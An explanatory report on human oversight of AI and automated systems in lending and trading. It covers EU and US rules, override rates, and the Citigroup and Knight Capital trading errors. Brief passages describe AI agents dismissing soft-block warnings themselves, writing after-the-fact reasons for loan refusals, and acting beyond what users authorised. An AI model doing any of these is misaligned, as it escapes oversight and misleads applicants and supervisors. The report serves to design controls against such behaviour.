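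Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the bank that uses it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) takes authority to mean the independence to question and challenge the AI's output. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a person to approve every loan, but someone who approves loans in name only lacks the authority and support that Article 26 requires. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but the GDPR duties already apply.

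**US refusal notices.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B do not require a human to make the credit decision. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell a consumer about a refusal, and it must give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further details, including the name of the agency that supplied the report and any credit score used.

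The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons for refusing credit must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the model refused the electrician because of his short credit history, the notice has to give that reason, even if an officer signed the decision. If an officer refused him, the reasons must relate to what the officer actually reviewed. An officer who signed without reviewing anything can't supply a reason, and if an AI agent writes a plausible one afterwards, the notice is inaccurate.

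### How to read override rates

An override rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that officers change. A bank should calculate separate rates for recommended approvals and recommended refusals, because it learns different things from each.

| AI recommends | Officer decides | What the bank later learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repays |
| Refuse | Approve | Whether the borrower repays, which tests the override |
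| Approve | Refuse | Nothing, unless the applicant borrows elsewhere |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing, unless the applicant borrows elsewhere |

A loan officer who overrides the AI's refusal may have to explain a default a year later, but one who overrides its approval will probably never have to explain that decision. If the bank judges officers only on defaults, it should expect too many refusals. Paying them by loan volume encourages too many approvals.

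Suppose an officer overrides 60 of 200 recommended refusals. Based on the profit and loss figures for the electrician's loan, the bank gains £10,800 if three of those borrowers default and loses £28,800 if 12 do. The override rate is 30% in both cases, so the bank can't judge the officer until it knows how the loans turned out.

A low override rate can mean that the model is accurate, that officers don't read the files, that overriding takes too much paperwork, or that officers have found another way to get the result they want. At the bank that Berg and colleagues studied, the rate was zero by design. A high rate can come from a poor model, useful local knowledge, distrust of good advice or favours to friends.

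To tell these apart, the bank can record the reason for each override and check whether those reasons predict repayment. It can also look for override rates that jump at the end of the month, when officers are short of their targets, or fall late in the day. If it assigns applications to officers at random, as the Chinese lender does, it can compare officers fairly. The most lenient officers will approve some applicants whom their colleagues would have refused, and whether those applicants repay gives the bank part of the missing evidence about refusals.

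The bank needs a second review of applications that the AI recommended approving but officers refused. It could also lend to a random sample of these applicants, provided they pass the affordability check. If 100 such borrowers repay about as well as the bank's other borrowers, the officers were refusing good customers, and their overrides were costing the bank money.

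## Overseeing AI in trading

A trading system can send hundreds of orders in a second, so a person can't review each one the way a loan officer reviews each application. A fault at Citigroup in May 2021 produced about 600 orders a second. At 30 seconds per order, a person would need five hours to check one second's output, and by then the prices would be out of date. For fast strategies, people therefore have to approve the system that produces the orders and leave the checking of individual orders to automatic limits.

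### What people approve instead of orders

On a fast strategy, people can approve four things:

1. The strategy, including what it trades, what makes it buy or sell, and how it behaved in tests. The tests should include days when prices jumped or a data feed failed.
2. Its limits on price, size, position and loss.
3. Each software release. For an AI agent, a new model version, a change to its instructions and a new tool all count as releases, because any of them can change its orders.
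4. Every change of limit.

One such approval can cover millions of orders, so it deserves far more time than any single order would.

Language models usually take seconds to respond, which is too slow for strategies that react in thousandths of a second. An AI agent is more likely to prepare slower orders or adjust the settings of an ordinary trading algorithm. If it adjusts settings, the firm should either treat each adjustment like a change to a limit or set a range in advance that the agent can't go outside.

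A person can approve each order when orders are slow, large or placed for a client. Suppose a pension fund tells its asset manager to sell 4 million shares at about £5 each, and an AI agent prepares the £20 million order. A dealer can check the share, direction, quantity and lowest acceptable price against the fund's own message in two minutes, so checking 60 such orders a day takes two hours. Once the dealer approves this "parent" order, an ordinary algorithm may split it into 2,000 small "child" orders and place them through the day within the limits, without separate approval for each.

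The dealer also needs to see any related orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, describes a case where a related order was missed in its *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup. In May 2018 a client moving its holdings to Citigroup needed the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The desk that handled rejections noticed only the purchase, split it in two and sent it again. Two million shares went through with no matching sale, which moved the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price reverted the next morning. The desk's screen did not link the two orders or rank its alerts by size.

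### The controls on an order's path

The table follows the pension fund's order, and its limits are invented. A limit can be a soft block, which the user can dismiss, or a hard block, which the user can't. The last column is a recommendation based on the separation of duties that payments also need.

| Control | Example | Who may alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | Rejects a sale more than 3% below the current price | Two people outside the trading desk |
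| Size limit | Rejects an order above £50 million, or above a quarter of a normal day's trading in the share | Two people outside the trading desk |
| Position limit | Rejects orders that could take the firm's own holding in one share above £30 million | The risk department, with a second approver |
| Loss limit | Halts a strategy that has lost £500,000 in a day | The risk department, with a second approver |
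| Soft block | Warns about any order above £10 million | The risk department sets the level, and a second dealer releases the order |
| Hard block | Enforces the four limits above | Nobody on the desk, and never the AI agent |
| Live monitoring | A person watches orders, trades and alerts | The monitoring team, which the desk can't tell to mute an alert |
| Kill switch | Cancels all open orders and blocks new ones | Any trader, monitor or risk officer may use it, but two people must agree to restart |

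The £50 million limit on single orders would not stop a thousand orders of £40 million each. The position limit has to catch those, and it must count open orders as well as completed trades.

Software has to enforce the last column, because people may not know the rule. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size on an automated quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases.

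Temporary changes also tend to become permanent. FINRA's *Market Access*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, recommends documenting the reason for each adjustment and making sure that temporary ones are reversed. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5%. It raised that threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the new level for more than two years.

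A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, so a person still has to deal with the shares the firm has bought or sold by mistake. The switch has to work even when the agent or the main trading screen fails, and the firm should test it regularly with very small real orders.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trading error made on 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday. A trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European stocks to hedge part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times what the trader meant to sell.

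The trader did check the total, but in a field that was wrong that morning. The field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index's last closing price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a warning box opened with 711 messages in a single list, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. A second box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

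| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refused them, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| **Whole basket (values rounded)** | **349** | **$444 billion** |

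An algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA later fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million.

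The hard blocks worked within their scope, but they applied only to orders in individual stocks, stopping any above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the $2 billion limit was roughly 12,000 times the average order. The desk had no hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and it was set at $4 billion in 2022. The FCA concluded that the same block in Europe would have cancelled every order.

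Citigroup added the $4 billion block within two weeks and cut the limit for a single share to $250 million. These changes prevent a repeat of this error, but a mistaken basket of $3 billion, more than twice what Citigroup sold that morning, would still pass the basket limit. A much lower block might stop genuine hedges, since the trader expected the client's trade to leave the bank with an exposure of more than $1 billion. A second person should approve baskets that are larger than routine but below the $4 billion block.

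### How a soft block turns review into a click

A soft block stops an order until a person decides whether it should proceed, much like an exception held for review. At Citigroup, that person was the one who had made the mistake. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 711 messages, of which 65 were about hard blocks. A single click dismissed the other 646, but the audit record would show that a person had considered 646 exceptions.

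The most useful warning was the hardest to find because it was at the bottom of the list. It came from a soft block on baskets above $100 million. The price feed was missing, so the warning stated only that the software could not find the basket's value because of a lack of market data. A control that can't calculate the number it is supposed to check should stop the order.

The FCA argues that well-designed pop-ups let traders pause and reflect. One message with the total at the top would certainly have been better than 711. But the trader also clicked through the second box, which was short and showed the $196 billion. Traders on this desk were used to dismissing warnings. In November 2020 one of them had closed a pop-up that correctly described a fault in the order, and later explained that these pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Like payment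 reviewers, traders stop looking for serious warnings when they see many harmless ones.

In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had already warned that managers of the European share-trading business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks, and that erroneous orders could disrupt the market as a result. A firm can count overrides for each trader and each rule. If traders override a rule 99% of the time, its threshold is probably too low or they have stopped reading the warnings.

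A better soft block would send the order to a second dealer, who types in the intended value from the client's instruction or the hedge calculation before seeing the order. Software would then compare that value with the order's, in this case $58 million with $444 billion. This takes longer than a click, so the firm has to set the level that triggers the block high enough to interrupt only unusual orders.

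A warning that can be dismissed, or soft block, may provide no review of an AI agent's orders. If the order system accepts an override from the agent's login, the agent can dismiss the warning itself and continue its task. When an agent's order triggers a soft block, the firm should hold the order as an exception that only a person can release, and that person should not be the one who gave the agent its instructions.

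### Three monitors and one trader

Citigroup's algorithm sold the shares gradually, at an average of about $100 million a minute, so live monitoring should have limited the damage. Someone who stopped the basket after three minutes would have kept total sales to roughly $300 million.

The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million, all from one trader, and did not escalate them. It was busy answering clients who asked why the market was falling, and it called other desks and read the newswires to find out. A separate risk team was monitoring, but its software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

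The trader found the error by looking at the bank's risk system. It should have shown a large positive exposure from the client's trade, but at 09:07 it showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order screen, saw the mistake and needed several attempts to cancel the basket.

The monitoring desk had already ignored 284 alerts, so more would not have helped. One alert for the whole basket, showing its total value and the trader's name, would have been much easier to act on. The desk should also have had the power and the duty to halt the trade first and ask the trader afterwards, because pausing a $58 million hedge for five minutes does very little harm compared with letting a $189 billion sale run.

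### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Unlike Citigroup's error, which began with one order, Knight Capital's began with a software release. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how Knight lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

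Knight was updating its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

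Between about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the market open at 9:30, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the open, the eighth server ran the old function on 212 small customer orders, and without the counter it kept sending child orders after each parent was complete. In 45 minutes the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

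Senior staff saw large positions building in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Staff also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, so those servers began running Power Peg as well.

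According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have found the server that was missed and prevented the loss. This was the most important approval, and it would have taken minutes. The second technician would have had to compare the code on all eight servers with the approved version, because the first technician's note that the job was done would not have shown the error. Software can make this comparison automatically before the market opens.

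The emails about Power Peg were the important alerts. The SEC found that the loss could also have been prevented if Knight had included them in its monitoring. Knight would have needed someone assigned to read them and a rule that the router stay disconnected until somebody had explained the error. It had almost an hour and a half between the first email and the opening of the market.

Both remedies fit this fault, but a hard limit on the firm's total position would also protect against faults nobody foresaw. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average. At that rate, a $100 million limit that blocked new orders would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. The loss would have been about $7 million if it had stayed in proportion to the position.

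A release can also switch off controls. In January 2021 Citigroup disabled some checks in its order router because another system already performed them, and a bug switched off the check for duplicate orders too. That May, the router sent more than a million orders in one share before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did, because the disabled check was the one that would have alerted Citigroup's monitors. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its systems only one at a time. After each release, a firm should therefore test the whole chain of systems with orders that ought to be blocked, and confirm that each one is.

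### What US and EU rules require

Knight broke the US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give others access to one. SEC (2013) describes the case, which ended in a $12 million penalty, as its first enforcement action under the rule. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls reasonably designed to reject:

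- orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders outside reasonable limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period;
- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of these limits. It can assign some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it can't assign the financial limits. A broker therefore can't leave its size limits to the company that supplies its AI agent. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" in place.

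The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, and the UK has kept its own version. A firm must set out how it will test a trading algorithm before using or substantially updating it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the release. The firm also needs pre-trade limits on orders, live monitoring, post-trade checks and a yearly self-assessment. Article 15 lets a firm send an order that its limits have blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional cases, after the risk function has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

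Article 12 requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), clarified that this does not have to be a single button for all orders in all asset classes. But a firm with several switches needs to know who will operate each one.

Neither set of rules requires a person to approve each order. Both focus on the limits, and RTS 6 also requires approval of releases. A sensible firm would take much the same approach to a fast strategy.

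RTS 6 covers trading in which an algorithm, whether or not it uses AI, automatically decides matters such as an order's timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. An AI agent that decides when to sell would seem to qualify. It would be risky for a firm to assume that its agent falls outside the rules because a person approves every order. In the Citigroup case, a person had typed the order, but the FCA still applied its rule on algorithmic trading because the order screen fed an algorithm.

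### What FINRA says about AI agents

In the *GenAI* chapter of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" as the first risk of AI agents. The second is agents going beyond what the user intended or had authority to allow. FINRA also warns that an agent's many steps of reasoning can be hard to audit.

FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, posted on 27 January 2026, adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An experienced trader knows without a written rule that an order to sell $444 billion of shares before nine on a bank holiday is a mistake, although one trader failed to notice such an order. A firm that replaces traders with agents has to encode such knowledge as hard blocks. The post also says that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on.

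These statements describe risks but do not specify which orders need a person's approval. FINRA was still gathering views, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reports that FINRA invited firms to explain how they were approaching agents. Mondaq's legal summary, *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI*, says that agents may act without meaningful human validation if firms do not clearly define and enforce their approval mechanisms.

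FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) includes agents that talk to users, agents that run business workflows, and agents that write, test and debug software or manage the systems it runs on. The software agents could cause a trading loss without ever placing an order. Knight's loss came from a technician copying files to servers, which such an agent could also do. A broker that lets an agent install trading software needs a second check of every release, by a person or a separate program that compares the servers directly.

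### Evidence on agents that place real orders

Public statements about trading agents contain much more about what the agents are meant to do than about how well they do it. For example, neither Singapore's SAFR proposal nor Schwab's count of blocked outside agents measures how accurately agents trade.

The Bank of England and FCA survey gives the best available figure on adoption, under 10% of respondents, but that figure combines trading with payments and customer outcomes. The share expecting agents to execute trades could be much lower. The figure also does not cover how many orders the agents send, whether a person approves them or how often they are wrong.

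To decide whether an agent needs approval for each order, a firm has to know how often the agent gets the share, direction, quantity or price limit wrong, and how many of those errors its limits would stop. Profits do not measure this, because an agent can make money in a rising market while ignoring its limits, or lose money while following every instruction correctly.

The asset manager in the earlier example could measure this without risking any money. For ten days, the agent prepares all 60 daily orders but sends none of them, while dealers prepare the same orders from the clients' messages. If all 600 orders match, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.5% for the agent's error rate. That could still mean one wrong order every three or four days, which is far too many if each is worth £20 million. To show that fewer than 1 order in 10,000 is wrong, the firm would need 30,000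 orders without an error. At 60 a day that would take about two years, and the firm would probably change the model before then. Having a dealer spend two minutes on each order is a much cheaper way to control the risk.
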